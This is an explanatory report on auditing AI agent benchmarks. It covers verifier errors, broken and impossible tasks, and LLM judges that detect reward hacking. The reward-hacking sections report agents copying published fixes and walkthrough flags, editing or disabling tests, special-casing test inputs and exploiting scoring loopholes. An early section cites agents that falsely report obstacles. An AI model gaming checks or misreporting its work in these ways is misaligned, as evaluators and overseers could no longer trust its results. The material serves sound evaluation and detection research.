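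An agent's report of an obstacle needs to be checked against the rest of the trajectory. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that claims "no booking system available" while its screenshots show a booking calendar. The paper's verifier counts this contradiction as a failure. It counts a run as a success if the agent met an obstacle, found another source and delivered the right result. This suggests that one blocked route is not enough to label a task broken, because another agent might have found a way around it.

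When instructions are under-specified, it is harder to tell whether the agent or the task is at fault. The same verifier credits an agent that asks the user for the missing information and penalizes one whose guess leads to an error. That is fair when there is a user to ask. On a benchmark with no simulated user, the agent has to guess, and a wrong guess is stronger evidence of a problem with the instruction than with the agent.

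### An audit of 150 failed computer-use runs

Dong and colleagues applied these labels to agents that operate websites and desktop software. They sampled 158 published runs from two collections, using a fixed random seed and spreading the sample across benchmarks, agents and, for the desktop tasks, applications. Every run had a score of zero and a step-by-step record of the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They used 8 runs to refine the labelling instructions and analysed the other 150.

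Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs. If a judge decided that the agent had genuinely failed, it also classified the cause, such as a bad plan or a click in the wrong place. The judges disagreed about the label or the cause on 74 runs. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and a random sample of 30 on which the judges had agreed, working independently and without seeing the judges' answers. If the groups agreed, their label was final, and if they differed, a majority vote decided it. The researchers accepted the judges' shared label for the remaining 46 runs.

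They concluded that 23 of the 150 FAIL verdicts (15.3%) were wrong, 16 because of verifier errors (10.7%) and 7 because of broken tasks (4.7%). Another 5 runs (3.3%) remained unclear.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Genuine failure | Verifier error | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (self-hosted websites) | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
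| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions on the open web) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. WebArena hosts its own sites, so they do not change, but its text matching rejects some correct answers. In one run, the agent was asked which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the verifier marked the answer wrong. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where sites can change or block them. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo, then tried Google and met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs. The question may have been answerable when it was written.

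On OSWorld, most of the wrong verdicts came from verifiers that did not recognise an alternative solution. The exception was a task that asked for the computer's battery percentage. The agent worked on a virtual machine where `/sys/class/power_supply`, the directory in which Linux lists batteries and other power sources, was empty. No agent could have read a percentage there, and further runs would also have scored zero. WorkArena checks specific records and fields in the business software, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdict in its 24 runs.

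In 36 of the 122 genuine failures, the agent repeated an action that had no effect, which can look like a broken environment. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues propose a program that flags repeated actions on an unchanging screen without using a language model. They have not tested it, and slow-loading pages would trigger it. A person would still have to work out whether the agent had ignored the feedback or the button was broken.

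### How reliable the labels are

The two LLM judges gave the same label to 92.7% of the runs, but most runs were genuine failures, so judges who gave that label by habit would often agree. Cohen's κ corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement at the level of chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Between the LLM judges, κ was 0.71 over all 150 runs. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, κ was 0.59 between the two human groups and between 0.19 and 0.32 when comparing the human groups with the LLM judges. Lower agreement is expected on those 104 runs because they include every case on which the LLM judges differed.

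The share of FAIL verdicts judged wrong depends heavily on the labeller. On the same 104 runs, it was 7.7% for Claude, 13.5% for both GPT-5.5 and one human group, and 20.2% for the other human group.

The verdicts on the 46 runs that no person reviewed depend on two judges that may share blind spots. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for correlated observations, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), gives the same figure and makes two such judges equivalent to about 1.7. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a panel of LLM judges that was unanimous on 48 of 53 disputed runs, but its majority matched the human label on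 only 41.

The judges also needed the screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed them, GPT-5.5 changed its label on 12 runs and Claude on 13. GPT-5.5 reported 8 verifier errors instead of 14, and Claude reported 6 instead of 10, apparently because good results could look like failures from the text alone.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. The overall rate of 15.3% has a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. By the same method, the interval is 10% to 42% for WebArena, which had 5 wrong verdicts in 23, and 0% to 14% for WorkArena, which had none in 24. The overall rate also depends on how many runs the researchers took from each benchmark.

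Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so they cannot estimate how many passes were wrong. If an agent scores 40% on 100 tasks and the audit's rates apply to its 60 failures, about 6 of those failures would become passes and about 3 would be removed as broken tasks, raising the score to 48%. A few false passes among the original 40 would cancel much of that gain.

### Going back into the environment

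A label based on the recording is a hypothesis, which an investigator can test by changing one thing and running again, as Transluce did in its experiments with missing programs. For the billing agent, an investigator can try the same save in a fresh copy of the container, then make the file writable, apply the agent's repair and run the tests. *Good Benchmarks* similarly suggests that people debugging a task turn the agent's log into a solution and step through it.

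An AI agent can do some of this work. In Lunette, a commercial tool that Fulcrum introduced in December 2025, investigator agents re-enter the environment to test a suspected cause of failure. *Agent Psychometrics*, which Fulcrum staff co-wrote, predicts which tasks agents will solve, so it is not an independent check on Lunette's diagnoses. A buyer would need to check those diagnoses against blind human labels, as with any LLM judge.

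*Veritas* gives an idea of how often such tests produce an answer. An LLM agent read the verifiers of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work, and wrote candidate results that it expected the verifiers to misjudge. The researchers counted a fault only after running a candidate against the real verifier. They confirmed 36 suspected faults and refuted 2, and one test failed to run. Another 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not score full marks in the researchers' copy of the environment. The confirmed faults affected 27 of the 82 tasks and included both accepting wrong results and rejecting right ones.

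Some cases remain inconclusive for any investigator. If the reference solution fails in the investigator's copy, either the task or the copy is broken. Live websites are harder to investigate because nobody can restore the state that the agent saw. A CAPTCHA that blocked one run may not appear when the investigator checks the next day.

Examining the recording more closely is a weaker substitute. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that judges a run from its last few screenshots, then explores the evidence along three paths and keeps a FAIL only if the exploration also ends in FAIL. On WebArena, 88.4% of its 431 initial FAIL judgements matched the benchmark's labels. After exploration it kept 212 of them, of which 92.0% matched. But 186 of the 219 judgements it set aside (85%) had matched too, so exploration separated good judgements from bad ones only slightly. The comparison also assumes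 that WebArena's official labels are correct, and Dong and colleagues disputed 5 of the 23 official failures they checked.

Hints can test whether an agent lacked information or skill. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose keeping the model, scaffold, budget and environment fixed while adding prepared hints one at a time over repeated runs. If a small hint reliably turns failure into success, the task may have left out something the agent needed, but if the agent needs extensive guidance, the task is more likely to be truly difficult. They have not run the experiment, and its result would depend on what the hint contained. For example, telling the billing agent who should receive the odd cent supplies a missing requirement, while telling it to work out the remainder and hand it out cent by cent supplies the skill the task was meant to test.

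## Establishing that a task can or cannot be completed

Explaining why one run failed does not settle whether any run could have succeeded. A task is achievable if there exists an allowed course of action such that an agent following it, from the state and instructions it receives, finishes within the budget with a result that meets the instructions and that the verifier accepts. In symbols:

∃ π ∈ *A* such that cost(π) ≤ *B*, *G*(π) = 1 and *V*(π) = 1

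*A* is the set of courses of action that the tools and rules allow, *B* is the budget, *G* indicates whether the result meets the instructions, and *V* is the verdict.

### Four conditions on a task

A well-made task meets four conditions, and any of them can fail on its own:

- The instructions, together with what the agent can find out in the environment, determine the goal.
- The tools, data and permissions that the work requires exist, and the agent can reach them.
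- The budget of steps, tokens and time is large enough.
- The verifier accepts a correct result whichever legitimate route led to it.

Four versions of the billing task show the difference:

| Version | Condition that fails | Can an agent still pass legitimately? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody says who pays the odd cent, and the test wants it on the first share | Instructions and verifier | Yes, by guessing right |
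| The instruction names the first person, but `billing.py` is on a disk that the agent cannot write to | Tools, data and permissions | No |
| The instruction names the first person, but the run ends after five seconds and the command line takes ten to start | Budget | No |
| The instruction names the first person, but the test expects 34, 33 and 34 | Verifier | No, because only a wrong result passes |

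The first version is achievable under the definition, which requires only one working route, but it is still unfair to an agent that reads the instruction another way. The first and fourth conditions are stricter than the definition because they cover every reasonable reading of the instructions and every correct result. Someone has to judge which readings are reasonable, so no program can check these conditions completely.

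### What counts as proof

One accepted run proves that a task is achievable, provided the agent followed the rules and the result is correct. Failed runs cannot prove that a task is unachievable, however many there are, because an untried course of action might still work. Repeated failures can make it more likely that the task is broken, but agents that share weaknesses may all fail at a task that is achievable.

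A successful run shows that a task can be completed only if the agent followed the task's rules and stayed within its budget. If an agent copies the developers' repair from the project's history, the verifier accepts the result, but the run does not show that an agent could write the repair itself. A run that used ten million tokens does not show that the task can be completed with one million.

A reference solution is weaker evidence than a legitimate run. If it passes, the verifier accepts at least one result and the environment can hold it. Three things remain unproven:

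- *The agent has enough information.* The developers' fix uses the names that the tests check for, while an agent may have to guess them, as in the SWE-bench Pro task that Shi and colleagues described.
- *The agent has the means.* The evaluation software may apply the reference solution with administrator rights or a network connection that the agent lacks.
- *The budget is enough.* Applying a finished repair takes seconds, and finding it may have taken its author a week.

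A passing reference solution also does not show that the verifier would accept a different correct answer, especially if someone wrote the tests from that solution.

Proving that a task is impossible requires an argument that covers every route. One way is to show that something every route needs is missing, as in the OSWorld task that asked for a battery percentage on a virtual machine without a battery. Another is to find a contradiction in the task itself, as in the τ-Bench tasks that an agent could pass only by breaking the company policy. Such a contradiction can be found without running an agent. The remaining way is to try every route, which is practical only in small environments.

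### Searching for a route through a website

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, apply such a search to small websites that a language model generates for training agents. The sites look plausible but often contain links that lead nowhere, prices that disagree between pages or buttons that change nothing in the database. Each task has an instruction and a completion constraint, which is a program that checks the state of the site. Their bounded trace analysis works as follows:

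1. Put the starting state in a queue.
2. Check the completion constraint on each state in the queue. If it holds, return EXECUTABLE and the actions that led there.
3. Otherwise, list every action that the current page offers and try each one.
4. Put each resulting state in the next queue, unless the search has already reached it.
5. Repeat up to a limit of *H*_max actions. If no state has met the constraint, return BLOCKED and the record of what was tried.

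Take an invented library site with the task "Reserve *Tides* for collection at the North branch". The constraint requires a reservation in the database for that book and that branch, and *H*_max is 6. The home page links to the catalogue, the catalogue links to the book, and the book's page has a button that opens a form. On the form the agent chooses a branch and confirms. In a faulty copy of the site, the menu offers only the Central branch. The search reaches these new states:

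| Actions taken | Working site | Faulty site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Home page | Home page |
| 1 | Catalogue | Catalogue |
| 2 | Page for *Tides* | Page for *Tides* |
| 3 | Empty form | Empty form |
| 4 | Form with Central chosen; form with North chosen | Form with Central chosen |
| 5 | Reservation at Central; reservation at North | Reservation at Central |
| 6 | (The search has returned EXECUTABLE) | None |

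On the faulty site, the search runs out of new states after six, so the task is impossible there. If *H*_max were 4, the search would also return BLOCKED on the working site, although five actions are enough to complete the task. That answer would be correct only for an agent with the same four-action limit. The algorithm returns the same label in both cases, so users should also record whether the search ran out of states or steps.

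An EXECUTABLE result can also mislead, because the search checks states against the constraint, not the instruction. If the library's constraint checked only that somebody had reserved *Tides*, the search would return EXECUTABLE on the faulty site, with a reservation at the wrong branch. In the notation of the definition, the result establishes *V* but not *G*. A search for the shortest accepted route may even be good at finding shortcuts that a verifier should have rejected.

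A shopping task from Zhang and colleagues had four faults. The agent had to buy a wireless mouse for under $30, but the mouse was priced at $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The route to the cart was missing, and the "Add to cart" button did not update the cart in the database. The constraint also required an order marked as placed, and no checkout button could mark one. That last fault would have made the task impossible even if the other three had been repaired.

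Across 500 generated sites, the analysis found a working route for 48.6% of tasks before any repair. Zhang and colleagues then used fixed checks and language models to find and repair faults, which raised the figure to 94.8%. Because the same kind of analysis had guided the repairs, they audited the result on 720 tasks. A separately written search that tried actions in a different order found routes for 92.9%, and the researchers completed 91.7% of a sample of 240 tasks by hand. For 2.3% of tasks, the original analysis had given a feasible label but both checks judged the task infeasible. These results support the EXECUTABLE labels reasonably well, though the researchers did the manual replay themselves.

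A finding that a task cannot be completed is less reliable than a finding that it can. On 80 unrepaired sites whose faults people had labelled, about one in eight of the feasibility faults that the system reported was a false alarm (precision 87.8%). An appendix describes a possible cause. The checker used during repair had GPT-4 propose a sequence of actions and then tested it. If GPT-4 fails to think of a working sequence, that is only weak evidence that the task is impossible, as it would be for any other agent.

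### Running a planner beside the agent

Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, use search to determine whether the agent or the environment caused a failure in classical reinforcement learning, where agents are typically small programs trained for one game or control problem. Differential testing gives the same input to two independent systems and compares the results. Their tool, AIProbe, generates many versions of an environment, runs the agent on each, and gives each to a planner that has the same actions as the agent but doesn't use its model of the world. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, AIProbe records an agent error. If no plan exists, it records an environment error.

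The planner estimates its distance from the goal by summing the differences between the current and desired values of each variable. It then samples sequences of roughly that many actions, tries them in the simulator, and continues from wherever they lead. When it reaches a failure state such as a crash, it backs up a step. If it finds no plan, a breadth-first search like the one in the library example is supposed to confirm that none exists.

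The method works best in Lava, a grid world in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on lava. Of 10,000 random versions, about 6,815 had no safe path. The unmodified agent solved every solvable version, so its 32% pass rate across all versions understated its ability. An agent whose model left out the lava failed about 2,138 of the solvable versions.

Lava is also very small. A 50-by-50 grid with four directions to face gives 10,000 positions, which a computer can search completely. Mehta and colleagues compared their planner with plain breadth-first search in four domains, allowing 30 minutes per version:

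| Domain | Breadth-first search: plan / no plan / timeout | AIProbe's planner: plan / no plan / timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Lava | 3,062 / 6,938 / 0 | 3,062 / 6,938 / 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 9,975 / 3 / 22 | 9,977 / 22 / 1 |
| Cooperative navigation | 9,872 / 0 / 128 | 9,939 / 34 / 27 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,411 / 20 / 8,569 | 1,472 / 817 / 7,711 |

The Flappy Bird row shows why a failed search does not prove a task impossible. AIProbe's planner solved 61 more versions than breadth-first search, so breadth-first search timed out on at least 61 achievable versions. The 817 "no plan" labels are also doubtful, because the planner samples action sequences and can run out of samples before trying every sequence. Breadth-first search established impossibility for only 20 versions in the same time, so most of the 817 are unconfirmed unless the confirming search ran for much longer.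 The two methods agree completely only in Lava.

The approach also requires a deterministic environment, in which the same actions always have the same effects. Mehta and colleagues could not separate agent errors from environment errors in BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot, because small rounding differences in the physics engine made results vary. In such an environment, a single sequence of actions is not enough to show that a task is achievable. Some way of reacting to events has to succeed often enough. Live websites and tasks with a simulated customer have the same problem.

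Coding and terminal agents can type any text at every step, so nobody can list all their possible actions. For these tasks, another agent or a person has to replace the planner.

### Making tasks impossible on purpose

Researchers can create impossible tasks with trustworthy labels by removing something a solvable task needs. Among other uses, such tasks can catch agents that cheat, since any pass must be false or come from breaking the rules. Here they are used to test whether agents notice that a task is impossible.

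Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, remove tools. Their method, FeasiGen, takes tasks with a fixed list of tools and collects successful runs by GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. It then removes every tool that all the successful runs used:

*C* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*_k and *T*′ = *T* \ *C*

*S*_j is the set of tools used in the *j*th successful run, *T* is the original tool list, and *T*′ is the list that remains. Suppose one agent books a flight with `search`, `book` and `pay`, and another uses `browse`, `book` and `pay`. FeasiGen removes `book` and `pay`, which both agents used, and leaves `search` and `browse`, the two ways of finding a flight.

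Every observed run may have used a tool that the task didn't require, so removing that tool may not make the task infeasible. Two people separately checked a sample of 283 tasks to see whether any remaining tool could replace the missing ones. After discussing 12 disagreements, they confirmed 268 tasks (94.7%) as infeasible. Eight of the other 15 tasks still had an equivalent tool. For example, FeasiGen had removed `dictionary` and left `wiki` and `search_engine`. In 2 others, the user's request already contained the value that the missing tool would have looked up. The notes on the remaining 5 gave no clear reason.

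Cheng and colleagues state that they kept only tasks that all the models had completed. But the infeasible set includes 184 API-Bank tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed only 45.9% of the 209 original API-Bank tasks, or about 96. The runs used to construct the set may have had a different prompt or a looser test of success. If the test was looser, some tasks may have been unsolvable even before the removal.

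Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to fixed tool lists. Removing a payment tool does not make a purchase impossible for an agent that can open a browser.

In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) change the environment more broadly and keep the request the same. They first build an environment with a database and tools. A language model then proposes a task, and a separate solver, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempts it with only the public instruction and tools. The pipeline keeps the task only if the solver succeeds and its run passes again on replay. The verification rules are written before the solver starts, so nobody can fit them to its answer. A successful run is better evidence that the task can be completed than a reference solution is, because the solver has only the information a test agent would receive.

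Several language models then propose changes to the data, the tools or the constraints that would make the request impossible. One reviewer checks that the changed environment still makes sense. Another, which Luo and colleagues call the rescue policy, looks for an unintended route that still completes the task. If it finds one, the proposal goes back for revision. This produces a pair of environments for the same request, and the agent should act in one and abstain in the other. HERA-Bench contains 60 such pairs, which the researchers also reviewed by hand.

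The rescue policy addresses the weakness of FeasiGen's intersection by searching directly for alternative routes, but it may miss one that a stronger agent would find.

### How well agents recognise an impossible task

Cheng and colleagues told nine models to first judge whether the available tools were enough for a task, and to answer STOP if not. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model carried on. Averaged over four data sets, it was lowest for GPT-5.5 (23.5%) and highest for Qwen3.5-9B (73.9%). Carrying on used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping. Some of the apparent mistakes must be labelling errors. If 5.3% of all 1,036 tasks were really feasible, about 55 would be mislabelled, compared with the 223 cases in which GPT-5.5 carried on.

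The rate fell to 2.6% when one model planned and another carried out the plan. That figure is hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues tested these pairs of models only on infeasible tasks, where a planner that always stopped would score perfectly.

They also report that models correctly completed between 223 and 678 of the infeasible tasks, possibly from memory. For every model and data set, this count equals the number of tasks on which the model carried on, so it probably includes wrong answers. Taken literally, the counts would mean that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 106 of the 107 τ-bench tasks from which FeasiGen had removed essential tools, after completing 17% of the originals. A manual check of 100 cases is more informative. In 91 of them, the model gave a final answer without using any required tool. A verifier that checks only the answer could accept some of these runs. But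 the instructions forbade models to substitute their own knowledge for a missing tool, so passing this way would not mean the task was achievable under those rules.

Testing a model on both the possible and the impossible task in a pair shows whether it recognises impossibility or just gives up easily. Luo and colleagues tested 20 models on HERA-Bench, first with a plain scaffold and then with one they had improved over six rounds by studying the failures of a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The improved scaffold added steps such as reconciling conflicting sources and checking permissions before acting.

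| Model | Abstains when it should: plain → improved | Gets both halves right: plain → improved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% → 91.7% | 70.0% → 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.0% → 76.7% | 38.3% → 61.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.7% → 83.3% | 48.3% → 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3% → 78.3% | 48.3% → 68.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.7% → 16.7% | 3.3% → 5.0% |

With 60 pairs, each pair counts for 1.7 points, so small differences mean little. The large gains from the scaffold suggest that much of the failure comes from how the agent works and not only from the model. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to abstain when appropriate was less useful. With this instruction, it abstained correctly on four more impossible tasks but completed three fewer possible ones, and it got one fewer pair right.

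These figures also indicate how far to trust an agent that declares a benchmark task impossible. GPT-5.6 Luna with the plain scaffold completed 68.3% of the feasible tasks, so it can have abstained on at most 31.7% of them. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and these rates carry over, the chance that a task is impossible once the agent has said so is at least

0.1 × 0.617 / (0.1 × 0.617 + 0.9 × 0.317) = 18%

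With the improved scaffold, the same calculation gives at least 28%. The true values may be well above these minimums, because some failures on feasible tasks will have been wrong attempts rather than abstentions. Even so, an agent's declaration that a task is infeasible is only a reason to inspect the task. The agent often names what is missing, such as a file or a permission, and a person can usually check that with a command or two.

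## Finding reward hacking by judging the transcript

Reward hacking has to be searched for differently from impossible tasks, because it occurs in runs that passed, which nobody has an obvious reason to inspect. There are usually too many passing runs for people to read, so evaluators have an LLM judge read them first.

### What the judge receives and returns

The UK institute's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST. It has described its system in detail. As CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains, the system gives each judge, or reviewer model, a prompt made up of:

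- a rubric listing the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, and an "other" category;
- the run itself, including the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the replies;
- facts about the task, including the original score and the intended solution.

The reviewer returns each category that applies, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also mark a run as an "unintended solution", meaning the cheating led directly to the pass. CAISI has three different models review each run and reports a detection if their average confidence is at least 5.

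Suppose the billing agent hard-codes the expected shares for 100 cents. If the three reviewers report special-casing with confidences of 9, 7 and 2, the average is 6 and the detection counts. If only one reviewer reports it, even a confidence of 10 gives an average of 3.3, assuming a missing report counts as zero. The cut-off therefore filters out a false alarm from one model, but also a real hack that only one model reports.

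CAISI groups cheating into *solution contamination*, in which the agent gets information that it would not have in the realistic setting, and *grader gaming*, in which it satisfies the verifier without doing the task. Judges look for a few common types, and most of them resemble something legitimate:

| Type | What the judge looks for | Legitimate behaviour that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the answer | The agent reads the published fix, a walkthrough or a later version of the code | Reading documentation or installing a package |
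| Altering tests | The agent deletes or loosens a check | Updating a test that the requested change made obsolete |
| Special-casing tests | The code recognises particular test inputs | Handling an exception that the instructions mention |
| Tampering with scoring | The agent interferes with what the verifier measures | Reaching the required result by an unusual but valid route |

Much of the work is teaching the judge what counts as reward hacking. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, for example by having them flag every internet search. People then check the flags and narrow the rubric. Runs on which the reviewers disagree are useful at this stage because they reveal unclear rules.

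The reviewers also needed facts that were not in the transcript. They struggled to infer whether the agent had passed, so CAISI added the score to the prompt. On security challenges, where the hidden string can be almost anywhere, they mistook ordinary solutions for shortcuts until CAISI gave them the official write-ups. CAISI does not report precision or recall for the finished system.

### What CAISI found

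CAISI ran the system over old logs from its own evaluations, and human reviewers checked every successful case of cheating that it reported. On the 40 tasks CAISI uses from Cybench, the reviewers found agents searching online for competitors' walkthroughs and submitting the flags given there. GPT-5 passed this way three times, o3 once, and the other models never.

Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI checked 14 models for guessing Cybench flags from the wording of the challenge. All of them tried this on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. No guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, which had no effect because the scoring program restores them before grading.

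Two other benchmarks had more successful cases:

- On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 passed twice after reading a newer version of the library it was supposed to fix. o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks or adding logic that served only the tests. In one of them the bug made an assertion fail, and o4-mini disabled the assertion.
- CVE-Bench asks the agent to exploit a particular software flaw and checks for an effect on a server, such as a crash. On CAISI's private version, with 15 tasks, five models caused the effect without using the flaw. Several of them found the same loopholes, which points to the verifier more than to any one model.

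CAISI warns that its system may have missed cases and that the number of runs per task varied between models, so the counts can't be used to rank the models. The newest model in these logs is GPT-5, from August 2025.

### Judging runs alone and in groups

CAISI's human checks covered only what the reviewers flagged, so they do not measure how much the system missed. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a benchmark of labelled coding transcripts that can be used to measure a judge's misses. Of its 517 transcripts, 249 contain no hacks. The rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of hack in four families: exploiting the tests, degrading the quality of the solution, exploiting information in the context, and manipulating the execution environment.

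Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the synthetic transcripts as conversations of about 26 messages, with instructions to make each hack emerge gradually and be hard to spot. Three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%. Their agreement on whether a transcript contained a hack had a Cohen's κ of 0.78.

Deshpande and colleagues had six models look for hacks in single transcripts and in groups of five or ten. Their "detection rate" is a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 for hacked and honest runs. (Elsewhere the paper describes it as the share of hacks found, which is a different quantity.) The main results were:

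- GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 45% on single transcripts and 63% in groups.
- Kimi K2 Thinking scored 37% on single transcripts, the best result among the open models and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.
- Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations on single transcripts but missed most of the hacks. It gained the most from groups of ten, improving by 34 points.

Random guessing would score about 50% on this mix of runs, so the single-transcript results are poor. Claude's judgments are still usable because its flags were reliable, although the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that a run was clean.

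Deshpande and colleagues credit the idea of treating reward hacking as an anomaly to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). With five runs, a judge can look for one that differs from the rest, whereas with a single run it has to decide from general knowledge whether the behavior is suspicious. For example, if four billing agents change how `split_bill` divides the sum and the fifth adds a special case for 100 cents and three people, the fifth stands out.

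The judges named the type of hack more accurately as the share of honest runs in the group rose from 25% to 90%. This reliance on honest runs is a weakness in training, because rewarding a hack leads more runs to use it. If all five billing agents special-case the test, none of them looks unusual. Comparing runs should therefore work best when a hack first appears. To use comparison later, an evaluator would need to keep some runs known to be honest.

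The size of the gain is also uncertain because the published prompt tells the judge to compare several transcripts and pick out the outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one. If the researchers used the same wording throughout, part of the difference may come from the prompt. Each TRACE transcript also has its own scenario, so the groups do not reproduce a training run, where an agent attempts one task many times and the attempts would be easier to compare.

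### Hacks that judges miss

The results depended strongly on the type of hack. Deshpande and colleagues measured how often a judge that had detected a hack also described it correctly, again as an F1 score. The models scored between 0.6 and 0.95 on hacks that modify tests or target particular test cases, but only between 0 and 0.4 on information leakage, tool abuse and manipulation of coding style. The human reviewers did well on both groups.

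Easily detected hacks leave evidence in the code, such as a deleted assertion or a list of expected answers. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found an LLM judge highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases. They used programming tasks where agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. To recognise less obvious hacks, the judge has to know the purpose of the task and what the agent was supposed to know.

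When Deshpande and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found three recurring mistakes:

- The simulated user accepted the result, and the judge took this as evidence that nothing was wrong.
- The agent openly admitted a shortcut, and the judge treated the admission as an excuse.
- The judge dismissed a degenerate solution as poor engineering.

TRACE counts excessive comments, repeated code and needlessly slow algorithms as reward hacks, but they are hacks only if the score rewards them. An agent that writes too many comments in a code fix graded by tests gains nothing from them, so a judge with a stricter definition would be right not to flag it. Some of the low scores for these categories may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a reward hack.

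TRACE also withheld its list of categories from the judges. CAISI's reviewers receive a rubric for the benchmark, the intended solution and the score, and CAISI found that such information helped. A judge given all of this would probably do better than the judges in TRACE, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Cheating by the scaffold and cheating by the agent

On public leaderboards, the scaffold is another possible source of false passes, because whoever submits a score supplies it, and it can contain the answers. If the prompts for the billing task included the expected list of shares, an agent could use it to pass, and the pass would be false even though the agent had not searched for anything or broken any rule it knew of.

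*Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a search through runs on public leaderboards, separates cheating introduced by the scaffold from cheating by the agent itself. It found 595 likely cheating traces from a single scaffold and confirmed 28 traces across six benchmarks in which the agent cheated. The two counts use different standards of evidence, so their ratio is not reliable. They do suggest that the two kinds occur unevenly, since one bad scaffold affects every run that uses it, while an agent has to find its own shortcut each time.

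The remedy depends on whether the scaffold or the agent cheated. Cheating by a scaffold disqualifies the submission but is little evidence about the model, while cheating by an agent will probably recur when the same model runs in another scaffold. A judge can tell the two apart only if the transcript includes the scaffold's prompts and files. Searches like this one also depend on runs being published. CAISI points out that outsiders could measure the effect of a leak in SWE-bench's project histories only because the SWE-bench leaderboard hosts the submitted runs.

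### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The highest published rate of answer lookup comes from *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an audit by Jain that Cursor published in June 2026. Cursor has a stake in the result because it sells a coding agent and its own model, Composer, which competes with the models it tested. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from real repairs to public projects, so the answers are often online.

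Cursor built an auditing agent to judge whether Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, had retrieved the known fix in each of 731 runs. The auditor saw the problem statement and the full run, but not whether the run had passed. CAISI told its reviewers the score because it wanted to know which passes were false. Hiding the score suits Cursor's narrower question, since an auditor that knew a run had passed might be more likely to suspect it.

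According to Jain, the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, it found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project history that came with the task. One agent reached a page that exposed the hidden tests and the reference solution.

Jain also describes a run in which an environment fault led to the search. The task, from the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, concerned a 2019 bug in the command-line program `jq`, but the container held a later version without the bug. The agent could not reproduce the bug, inferred that somebody had already fixed it, and searched for the fix.

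Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter setup, with the project history removed and internet access restricted to package registries:

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard | SWE-bench Pro, strict | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

Opus retrieved the fix in 63% of its passing runs, but its passes dropped by much less than that in the strict setup. If the 731 runs covered one task each, about 637 passed originally, about 401 of those after retrieving the fix, and about 534 passed in the strict setup. Even if all of the roughly 330 other tasks passed in the strict setup, including the 94 that had failed before, at least 204 of the 401 must have passed again. So Opus could apparently have solved the task itself in at least half of the runs where it copied the answer.

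Cutting off the internet lowers the strict score by also removing documentation that an honest agent might read. Some leaks may have survived and raised the score, because package registries remained open and CAISI had caught o3 installing a newer version of a library and reading the fix there.

Jain reports a drop of under one point for the older Opus 4.6 and concludes that newer models hack far more, though GPT models generally showed smaller drops. Hacking attempts were also more frequent when Cursor's prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

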